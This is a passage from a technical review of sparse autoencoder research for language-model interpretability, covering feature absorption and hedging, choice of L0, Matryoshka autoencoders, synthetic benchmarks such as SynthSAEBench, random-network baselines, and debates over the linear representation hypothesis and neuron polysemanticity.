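The error is 0.1 at θ = 0, where the latent represents only the parent, and falls to a minimum of about 0.07 at roughly 17 degrees. Mixing in some of the child adds a small error on inputs that contain only the parent, but reduces the error by more on inputs that contain both. A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent this mixing, because it never makes the latent active on more inputs.

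Strict hierarchy is not necessary. If the second feature is merely more likely when the first is present, the latent still mixes in some of it, though a strong enough penalty can prevent this when the correlation is weak. If it is less likely, the latent mixes in a negative amount, and the penalty does not prevent that. For both kinds of correlation, an autoencoder with two latents recovered the features correctly. Correlation therefore does not always defeat the method when the dictionary is wide enough, but a parent and child cause trouble at either width:

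| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | the pressure for sparsity | the reconstruction error |
| Features affected | a parent and its children | any correlated features |
| Dictionary width | worse when wide | worse when narrow |
| Error in the latent | encoder and decoder disagree | encoder and decoder both mix features |

Hedging is harder to demonstrate in a language model, where nobody knows the missing features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should lose the part that the new latents represent. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions, and used a copy without extra latents to account for the additional training.

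On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not disappear at 65,536. In a separate test that added a single latent, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets, among other things. This fits the parent-and-child account. However, an old latent that had covered two similar features would also change when one of them got its own latent, so the measure cannot fully separate hedging from feature splitting.

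### The wrong number of active latents

An autoencoder can also mix features when it has a latent for each, if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the autoencoder moved away from the correct directions during training, even though it had started there, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative part. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could similarly take on a meaningless negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature.

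A larger version had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. Setting L0 to 18 produced some mixed latents but left many correct, while setting it to 5 damaged every latent. At an L0 of 5, the squared error was 2.73 for the learned dictionary and 4.88 for the correct one. Researchers often compare autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, and here they would have chosen the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that below the true L0 the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent will move away from it.

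The order of training mattered too. An autoencoder that started with L0 too high and lowered it to 11 still found the right features, but one that started with L0 too low never fully recovered.

One proposed test for real models is to measure the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents, because latents that share mixed-in features should be less perpendicular. In the toy data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents to detect labelled concepts worked best at about the same L0. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100 and may well be too sparse.

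The figure of 200 is a rough guide. In one Gemma layer, the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it mainly to rule out values that are clearly wrong. Their main toy features were perpendicular. If real features come in families with similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues suspected, the correct dictionary will contain similar latents and may not have the lowest average cosine. One L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, the Gemma autoencoder seemed too sparse for some latents and not sparse enough for others.

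This is consistent with Conjecture's finding that a roughly tenfold range of L1 penalties worked, because the penalty sets L0 only indirectly. By the shrinkage formula, an autoencoder loses features weaker than λ/2. Since the planted strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would lose under 1% of active features at the weak end of the range and about 7.5% at the strong end. L0 would therefore have stayed between about 4.6 and 5, close to the true value of 5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw something similar with JumpReLU autoencoders on their correlated toy data, where L0 stayed near the correct value for a wide range of sparsity settings.

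Very different penalties probably led to nearly the same L0 in 2022, so the wide range of penalties does not show that the method tolerates a wrong L0. The data also made the task easier, because mixing nearly independent features does little to reduce an autoencoder's loss. With correlated features, lowering L0 from 2 to 1.8 was enough to spoil the dictionary.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to repair splitting, absorption and merging, all of which get worse as dictionaries grow. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls. The autoencoder orders its latents and trains several dictionaries at once, each consisting of the first m latents for a different m. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

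Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

The smallest dictionary has to rebuild the input without help from later latents, which favours general features. Later latents can add detail.

The parent-and-child example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent's latent. When both features are present, the small dictionary's squared error is 1 if this latent is active and 2 if it is inactive, because the dictionary then reconstructs nothing. Since the pair occurs on 5% of inputs, absorption adds 0.05 to the average squared error. With λ = 0.1 and the L1 penalty applied to both dictionaries, absorption reduces the average penalty by only about 0.008.

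Bussmann and colleagues generated 20-dimensional data from a tree of features, in which a child could appear only with its parent. A standard autoencoder's parent latents were inactive whenever a child was present, but the Matryoshka version recovered the features almost exactly. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka version had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

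But the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they are prone to hedging. In the example above, the small dictionary could reduce its error further by tilting the parent's latent towards the child. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso concluded that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging.

They proposed giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight can make the two errors cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, setting each inner dictionary's weight to about three quarters of the next larger one's improved several measures, but not all. One weight cannot balance the errors for every feature, because the right weight depends on how often each child appears with its parent.

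*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also does not guarantee that different runs will learn the same latents. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger synthetic test that includes both correlation and hierarchy. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered its planted features better than the other designs did, but no design recovered them perfectly.

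## Many rare features in few dimensions: larger synthetic tests

Conjecture planted two features per dimension, and readers objected within days that a real network must hold far more. Autoencoders for language models now often have 16 to 64 latents per dimension. In 2026 two groups planted a similar number of features per dimension, and both found dictionaries that reconstructed the data well without containing the planted features.

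### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) represented 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active in each data point. They activated independently of one another, with strengths clustered around 1. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

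In the first version, every feature was active on 0.625% of data points. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the planted directions. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, even though they all explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent. The best match expected by chance is about 0.34.

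Korznikov and colleagues attribute the result to TopK's stricter rule of exactly 20 active latents per data point, which leaves less room for other solutions than a fixed average does. They did not test this explanation. The result is surprising because the true number of active features varied from about 11 to 29, and only the looser designs can match that variation.

In the second version, feature frequencies ranged from about 6% down to three in a million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

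A short calculation from the feature frequencies shows that the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%. A dictionary can therefore lack more than half the features with almost no loss in reconstruction. This is a serious failure for anyone who wants a complete list of a network's features.

### How a wrong dictionary reconstructs the data

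Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the data. A score of 0.67 is very weak evidence of even partial success when so many features share so few dimensions.

Take 3,200 random directions that have nothing to do with the planted ones. For any data point, the 20 closest have an average cosine of about 0.28 with it. Now add up the k closest directions, each with an average cosine of c. Their sum has a length of kc along the data point. The parts that point elsewhere are unrelated to each other, so their squared lengths add up to k(1 − c²). With the best overall scale, the sum explains a share of

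kc² / (kc² + 1 − c²)

This equals 0.63 for k = 20 and c = 0.28. An untrained dictionary could therefore come within a few points of the three trained dictionaries that failed. In Conjecture's data, the five closest of 512 random directions would explain only about 13%, so good reconstruction was much better evidence there.

Crowding also makes it hard to tell which features are active. If the encoder estimates each planted feature's strength with a dot product, interference typically shifts the estimate by about 0.48, while active features have a strength of about 1. Only six or seven of the 20 largest estimates would belong to features that are present. TopK's 99.9% therefore applies only to directions. Training can find a direction by averaging out interference over many data points, but an encoder has to identify the active features from a single data point.

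### Random baselines on language models

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores for autoencoders on language models would reveal a failure like this. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions. One had a frozen random decoder, one had a frozen random encoder, and one had a decoder whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

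Besides reconstruction and interpretability, the other two tests were sparse probing and RAVEL. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates texts with and without a labelled concept, then measures how accurately that latent classifies new texts (guessing gives 0.5). RAVEL tests targeted editing. For example, it moves latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The RAVEL score averages how well the edit changes the target attribute and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

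| BatchTopK, Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, L0 of 160 | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model's descriptions of the latents predicted their activity with 0.90 accuracy for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with the restricted decoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They criticize the evaluations, not sparse autoencoders themselves.

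Their statement that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong, because no single baseline comes close on every score. In significance tests over three seeds, the trained version was better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of the 60 comparisons of probing and editing. The editing scores should also be measured from about 0.5 rather than zero, because an edit that changes nothing gets that score by leaving every other attribute intact. On Llama, one baseline that reconstructed nothing scored 0.485, and the trained autoencoders scored only about 0.53. The frozen decoder's score of 0.55 on Gemma is therefore close to no effect.

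The restricted decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 lets training turn each direction up to 37 degrees from its starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so that turn can raise its cosine with the feature to about 0.6, compared with typically 0.02 for an unrelated direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 latents is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out exact matches, but useful partial matches are still possible, and the encoder can still be trained freely.

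The frozen decoder is stronger evidence against explained variance as a measure. For 160 active latents, the formula for random directions predicts 0.41 on Gemma and 0.30 on Llama. The BatchTopK baselines scored 0.43 and 0.27 with directions drawn uniformly from the sphere. The table's 0.57 is for directions drawn to match the spread of Gemma's activations. The size of the dictionary could therefore account for a third to a half of what a trained autoencoder explains.

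Frozen versions of TopK also scored nearly as well as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK succeeded on planted data only because the setting was simple. That does not follow, because by their own argument one cannot tell from these scores whether an autoencoder has found the features.

### A benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to compare sparse autoencoder designs on one large, shared set of planted features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active at a time. Feature frequencies follow a power law. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. In these trees, a child can be active only when its parent is active and its siblings are not, and it becomes stronger when its parent does.

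The benchmark correlates features by generating correlated random numbers, one per feature, and activating each feature whose number passes a threshold. Unlike Conjecture's procedure, this correlates the features themselves, but the correlations are weak at the standard setting. By a rough calculation, two features that are each active 1% of the time typically have a correlation of about 0.004, hardly more than the limit for Conjecture's data, so nearly all the dependence between features comes from the trees.

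The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because a language model presumably has more features than any dictionary trained on it. No dictionary of that size can contain everything, so the test is whether each latent learns one feature cleanly. One score pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosines, as Song and colleagues did. Another treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and computes its F1 score, which is high only if the latent rarely misses the feature and rarely responds without it. The benchmark's documentation gives these results for an L0 of 25, the true average for the 4,096 most common features:

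| Design | Detection (F1) | Matched cosine | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| L1 penalty | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The design that explains the most variance is the worst at detecting features, and the best detector ranks next to last in explained variance. The differences between designs depend on L0. At an L0 of 20, the F1 scores of BatchTopK and JumpReLU rise to 0.82, close to Matryoshka's 0.86, and BatchTopK has a slightly higher matched cosine than Matryoshka. The documentation attributes the improvement to absorption, which lowers the number of active latents needed.

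Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features, using labels that show when the feature is active. The average F1 score was 0.97, so a single direction and a threshold are enough to detect nearly all of these features. An autoencoder latent has both, but the autoencoders did worse because their training objective led them to learn other directions. The narrow dictionary contributes to this by encouraging hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the narrow dictionary as part of the problem to solve, because the same limitation arises with language models.

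They call the benchmark a lower bound because every feature is a direction by construction, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. That argument holds only if the planted difficulties resemble real ones. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchy goes.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. With 100 active latents, TopK had an MMCS of 0.83, BatchTopK 0.49 and Matryoshka 0.38. The two sets of results are hard to compare because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, and Korznikov and colleagues probably used wider dictionaries. If MMCS averages over all 16,384 features, a dictionary of 4,096 latents can score at most about 0.36, because three quarters of the features have only a chance match.

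### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well

A Matching Pursuit autoencoder has no separate encoder. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the data point, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains, for k rounds in total. This is more powerful than an ordinary encoder, which has to choose all the active latents in one step and can't correct for their overlap.

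Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features fixed, which makes the directions overlap more in fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit, whose explained variance rose even though its detection and matched cosines got worse.

In each round, subtracting the best-fitting direction removes a share c² of the remainder's squared length, where c is the cosine between the two, whether or not the feature is present. A close fit is easier to find when the directions are crowded into fewer dimensions. Among 4,096 random directions, the best fit has a cosine of about 0.13 in 768 dimensions and 0.22 in 256. Over 25 rounds, an untrained dictionary would therefore explain roughly 35% of the squared length in 768 dimensions and 70% in 256.

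Bricken and colleagues had worried in 2023 that a powerful solver would find features the network cannot read. On SynthSAEBench, the solver instead found combinations that were not features. Its latents also duplicated one another more often. When each latent was matched to its closest feature, the number of different features matched was only 83% of the number of latents, compared with 98% or more for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka.

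### Whether common benchmarks track the planted features

Researchers usually compare autoencoder designs on SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) rebuilt three of its tests to work with planted features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven values of L0, and used rank correlation to check whether each test ranked them in the same order as their matched cosines. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

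Sparse probing passed, with a correlation of 0.70 when it used a single latent. With 16 latents, the correlation was 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for concepts that combine several, such as "the letter L", which might combine a feature for the capital with one for the lowercase letter. For features too rare for the dictionary to include, the correlation was weak or negative, as it should be. But the test had little room to distinguish good autoencoders from better ones. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99, although matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

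The other two tests did badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents most important to a classifier for one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for similar classes still work. At the standard setting, its correlation with the matched cosines was −0.03. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a classifier on biased data, for example where all the doctors are men, and measures how much removing the latents for gender reduces the bias. Its correlation was 0.65 when it removed 10 latents, the standard number, but −0.64 when it removed 500. Even at the standard setting, it ranked a perfect dictionary, with exact features and activations, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

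Both tests also gave suspect results on Gemma-2-2B, where their scores with 500 latents fell during training, as if the autoencoders were getting worse. Chanin recommends against using either test. The evidence from planted features comes mainly from one synthetic model, but the falling scores are an independent sign that the tests are unreliable.

In the audit, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a published Gemma autoencoder, so that every latent wrote the wrong direction. Sparse probing and interpretability scores did not change, because both tests use only the encoder, while the editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. This explains why restricting the decoder reduced interpretability so little in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, because the encoder could still learn when to respond. A random encoder with the right L0 did lower the scores, but they stayed fairly high. With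 five latents, its sparse probing accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the original.

Sparse probing can therefore rank autoencoders in roughly the right order, even though a random autoencoder scores well. Automated interpretability and editing have not been checked against planted features, because automated interpretability needs real text and editing needs a real language model.

Small differences are unreliable on nearly all the tests. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant came out best for each seed, so if a researcher trains each variant only once, the choice of seed may determine which one looks best.

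### How crowded the planted data are

How far do these failures apply to real models? Features per dimension is a poor guide, because what makes features hard to separate is the overlap between their directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an exact formula for random directions. If F is the cumulative distribution of the squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions, the probability that a feature's largest overlap with the n − 1 others is at most x is

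F(x²)ⁿ⁻¹

Setting this to one half gives the typical largest overlap. The values in the table are new estimates from this formula, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report 0.15 for their own data. Their shortcut, √(ln n / d), gives 0.11 for that data, which is too low. The last column uses √(k/d) to estimate the typical false reading for an absent feature when k equally strong features are active, as a fraction of each one's strength.

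| Data | Features per dimension | Typical largest overlap | Active at once | False reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture: 512 in 256 dimensions | 2 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Korznikov and colleagues: 3,200 in 100 | 32 | 0.36 | 20 | 0.45 |
| SynthSAEBench: 16,384 in 768 | 21 | 0.15 | 34 | 0.21 |
| Hypothetical: a billion in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 | about 434,000 | 0.13 | 200 | 0.29 |

The figure of 200 active features in the last row is Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's rough estimate for Gemma, from their earlier work on L0.

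Overlap depends far more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. Even a billion random directions in Gemma's space would overlap less than Conjecture's 512 did, and reaching an overlap of 0.36 in that space would take around 10⁷⁰ features. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test could only be harder than theirs, because it would add correlations, but a realistic number of dimensions would make it much easier. The near-total failure of three designs on equally common features is therefore weak evidence about language models.

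The last column is less reassuring. A language model with 200 active features would have about twice as much interference as Conjecture's data, though less than the 100-dimensional test. Real overlap could also be much higher than these estimates if features come in families with similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues suspected.

Two of the failures do not depend on extreme crowding. Rare features contribute little to the reconstruction error in any number of dimensions, so training puts little pressure on an autoencoder to learn them. The directions in SynthSAEBench overlap less than those in Conjecture's data, yet no autoencoder design fully recovers the features. Hierarchy, unequal frequencies and a dictionary that is too narrow are enough to prevent full recovery even when the directions are nearly perpendicular.

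### Small designs for narrow questions

Researchers still use two features per dimension when their question does not depend on scale. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) studied why some autoencoders have many dead latents. They planted 100 features in 50 dimensions, with exactly five active at a time, then added a constant offset to every data point and varied its size. A latent whose initial direction points away from a large offset receives a negative input on every data point, so its ReLU outputs zero from the start.

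If γ is the length of the offset divided by the overall spread of the data around it, the predicted share of latents that start out dead in this way is

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 data points. At γ = 5 this gives about 20%, and for very large offsets it approaches one half. The planted data followed the curve closely. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ also predicted which layers would have the most dead latents of this kind, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Subtracting the mean before training removed nearly all of these deaths. In the protein model AlphaFold3, where competition between TopK latents kills many more, it cut the share that started out dead from 98% to under 5%.

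These data are not easy even with only two features per dimension, because the typical largest overlap in 50 dimensions is about 0.37, slightly more than in the test with 3,200 features. Simon and colleagues, however, studied an effect that depends on the offset and spread of the data, rather than whether an autoencoder recovers the planted directions. They could check this effect on real activations without knowing any true features.

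## Whether real activations are sparse sums of fixed directions

Every planted dataset so far, from Conjecture's 512 features to SynthSAEBench, consists of sums of a few fixed directions because the experimenters built it that way. Recovering those directions shows that a method works if activations have this form, but not that a language model's activations do. Finding a dictionary for a language model doesn't show this either, because an autoencoder will produce a dictionary for any data.

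The assumption has several parts, and each could be false on its own. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes two of them from Chris Olah. One is that a network represents two features together by adding their vectors. The other is that a longer vector represents a stronger feature, or more confidence in one. Sparse dictionary learning also requires few features to be active at once and each feature to keep the same direction on every input.

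### Features on a circle

Some properties don't look like a list of separate features. A curve in an image, for example, can have any orientation. A network could store the angle as one number, or as a sine and a cosine, but Inception v1 has about ten neurons that each respond to a range of orientations. In one of Anthropic's May 2023 notes, Olah and Josh Batson asked why networks so often do this.

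They took the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* and replaced its independent features with a large number of features at equal angles around a circle. For each data point they drew a random angle θ and a strength m. The feature at angle φ then had the value

x_φ = m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ| ≤ πℓ/2, and 0 otherwise

The length scale ℓ sets how far the activity spreads. For example, with 100 features and ℓ = 1/2, the roughly 25 features within 45 degrees of θ are all active.

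As they varied ℓ, the network broke the circle into discrete units. They called this emergent discretization and suggested that it might be what people mean by "features". They also called the results extremely preliminary, and there were hints that the break-up at the smallest length scale was a failure of training.

When ℓ = 1, the network does not need discrete units. It can store every feature in a single plane, as an arrow at the feature's own angle. The hidden vector then points towards θ, and its dot product with the arrow at φ is proportional to m cos(φ − θ). The ReLU removes the negative values, so two dimensions can hold any number of these features with almost no error.

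A sparse autoencoder trained on those hidden vectors would still find latents, but there would be no correct number of them, as with the arc of directions described earlier. If n latents are spaced at equal angles, a vector midway between two neighbours adds 1/cos(180°/n) times its length to the L1 penalty. This is 15% more than the minimum with six latents and 3.5% more with twelve.

Joshua Engels and colleagues later found circular features in real language models, including a ring for the days of the week. A linear readout still works on a ring, as Hewitt points out, so it is a weaker counterexample than it may seem. Seven days around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so the dot product between neighbours is 0.62. A readout along Friday's direction with a bias of −0.62 gives 0.38 on Friday and zero on every other day.

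An autoencoder with one latent per day would therefore reconstruct the ring perfectly, with one latent active at a time and the lowest possible L1 penalty. But the list of latents would omit the order of the days. A network could work out "three days after Friday" by rotating the plane, and someone reading the seven latents would miss this unless they also looked at the angles between the latents' directions.

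### The evidence for directions

The case for treating concepts as linear directions is that methods based on this idea often work. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the concepts that researchers have both detected along a direction in a model's activations and changed by adding or subtracting that direction. Hewitt, who criticizes relying on the idea, agrees that linear probes and steering by addition both work well.

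Work on the board game Othello also supports the hypothesis. Li and colleagues trained a language model on Othello moves and found that it represented the board, but apparently not linearly. Neel Nanda then found a linear representation, which tracks whether the piece on a square belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Anthropic's May 2023 notes call this perhaps the strongest evidence yet, because the hypothesis correctly predicted a result that the evidence at the time contradicted.

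Hewitt's own experiments used steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks depending only on how much of it is added, which contradicts the idea that a vector's length means intensity. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task. If adding vectors combined their concepts, this would not happen.

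One could object that an optimizer found these vectors and that ordinary text may never produce them. Hewitt answers that nobody has a defensible definition of a natural direction, and that vectors found this way steer better than the alternatives. That is a fair reply about steering, but it matters less for dictionary learning, which needs only the activations on ordinary text to be sums of directions. The experiments don't test whether they are. They do show that a latent's direction alone may not determine its effect, because a large activation could do something different from a small one.

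### Autoencoders on random transformers

Even if activations are sparse sums of directions, the network may not have learned those directions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using randomly initialized transformers, which have learned nothing. The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title makes a narrower claim, about the metrics.

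They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active at a time. Besides the trained models, they used three kinds of random one:

- the model's weights as they were before any training
- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place

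A control kept the trained weights but replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token appeared, so no token had a consistent vector.

For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 latents. It then used each explanation to judge whether markers in a text surrounded the tokens that activate the latent. In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The random models were also much closer to the trained one than to the control on measures of reconstruction. The gap in interpretability between trained and random models was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M.

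The latents themselves differed between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over distinct tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of three bits. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Their latents were easy to explain because most detected only one or a few tokens.

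Why should a random network have readable latents at all? Part of the answer is that multiplying by a matrix preserves a sparse sum. If x = a₁f₁ + … + aₙfₙ, then for any matrix W,

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + … + aₙ(Wfₙ)

A linear map turns a sparse sum of fixed directions into another sparse sum with the same coefficients but different directions. A transformer's input is already sparse in this sense, because each token's embedding is one of about fifty thousand fixed directions. A network with random weights can therefore preserve much of this structure without any training.

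Heap and colleagues examined this with Conjecture's planted data. They first repeated the original result, recovering the planted features nearly perfectly over a range of L1 penalties. They then compared the planted data with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation, which has no sparse features. The autoencoders needed much less activity to explain a given share of the variance in the planted data than in the noise, so this comparison can detect sparse structure. But the difference nearly vanished after both datasets had passed through a small random network, which seemed to make even the noise look sparse.

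The same comparison comes close to testing the assumption on real vectors. In a single run, the advantage over matched noise was smaller for GloVe word embeddings than for Conjecture's planted data, so the embeddings look less like sparse sums. This isn't strong evidence against the assumption, because a sum of many overlapping features also looks more like Gaussian noise as the number of active features grows.

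Other results limit how far the finding extends. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the input the way words are. They also cite Anthropic's one-layer study as a case where interpretability scores separated trained networks from random ones. The evidence there is mixed, since the shuffled transformer had the higher median in one of the automated tests. Gerasimov and colleagues found a clearer separation between GPT-2 and their random copy of it by comparing random seeds.

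Heap and colleagues recommend running random baselines routinely, much as Korznikov and colleagues did with frozen encoders and decoders. Heap's group doesn't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to feature attribution, probing and even causal analyses. Their title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They want researchers to test explanations of a network against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain those explanations are.

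### Separable directions and the network's own

Sharkey, who led the 2022 work, later held that a sparse autoencoder finds separable directions in the activations, but not necessarily the ones the network uses. The random transformers are an extreme example, since their directions are separable but serve no learned purpose.

The two can also differ in a trained network. The three colours and three shapes from earlier can each have a perpendicular direction of length 1, with a blue square represented as the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. A neuron in the next layer can detect blue by reading the "blue" direction. Another can detect blue squares by adding its readings of "blue" and "square" and subtracting 1, which gives 1 for a blue square and 0 for anything else. The network can therefore use fifteen features, six simple and nine combined, and read each linearly.

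But the activation vector is not a sum over all fifteen, because adding a "blue square" direction to "blue" and "square" would count the same thing twice. A dictionary has to describe the vector with either two simple latents or one combined latent. As in the earlier examples of merging, the L1 penalty favours combined latents if the dictionary has enough of them, whether or not any neuron detects blue squares. If the network uses both simple and combined features, either dictionary will be incomplete.

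So even if every feature is linearly readable, the activations need not be a sparse sum of all the features. Causal tests like those Bricken and colleagues ran on the Arabic latent can rule out directions the network ignores, but they would not settle this case. Removing the combined "blue square" latent would change the output even if later neurons read only "blue" and "square".

### Neurons reconsidered

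In 2022 and 2023, mixed neurons were a main reason to look for other directions, but they were not enough to establish superposition. Lawrence Chan's 2024 post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, two perpendicular features lie at 45 degrees to a pair of neurons, so both neurons respond to both features even though there are no more features than dimensions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and adds that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even without superposition.

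In October 2026 Cammarata went further and argued that the neurons were never badly mixed. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing.

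Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If that is typical, a neuron's strongest examples can look arbitrary even though it came to detect them through a series of related steps.

Cammarata's results on Inception v1 conflict directly with superposition. Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the small ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things. The toy models of 2022 conflict less with this finding than they first appear to. Most of their features were independent, so there were no related features to combine. When Elhage and colleagues correlated features, related pairs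 merged once the model ran short of dimensions.

Critics think the conclusions go further than the evidence supports. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

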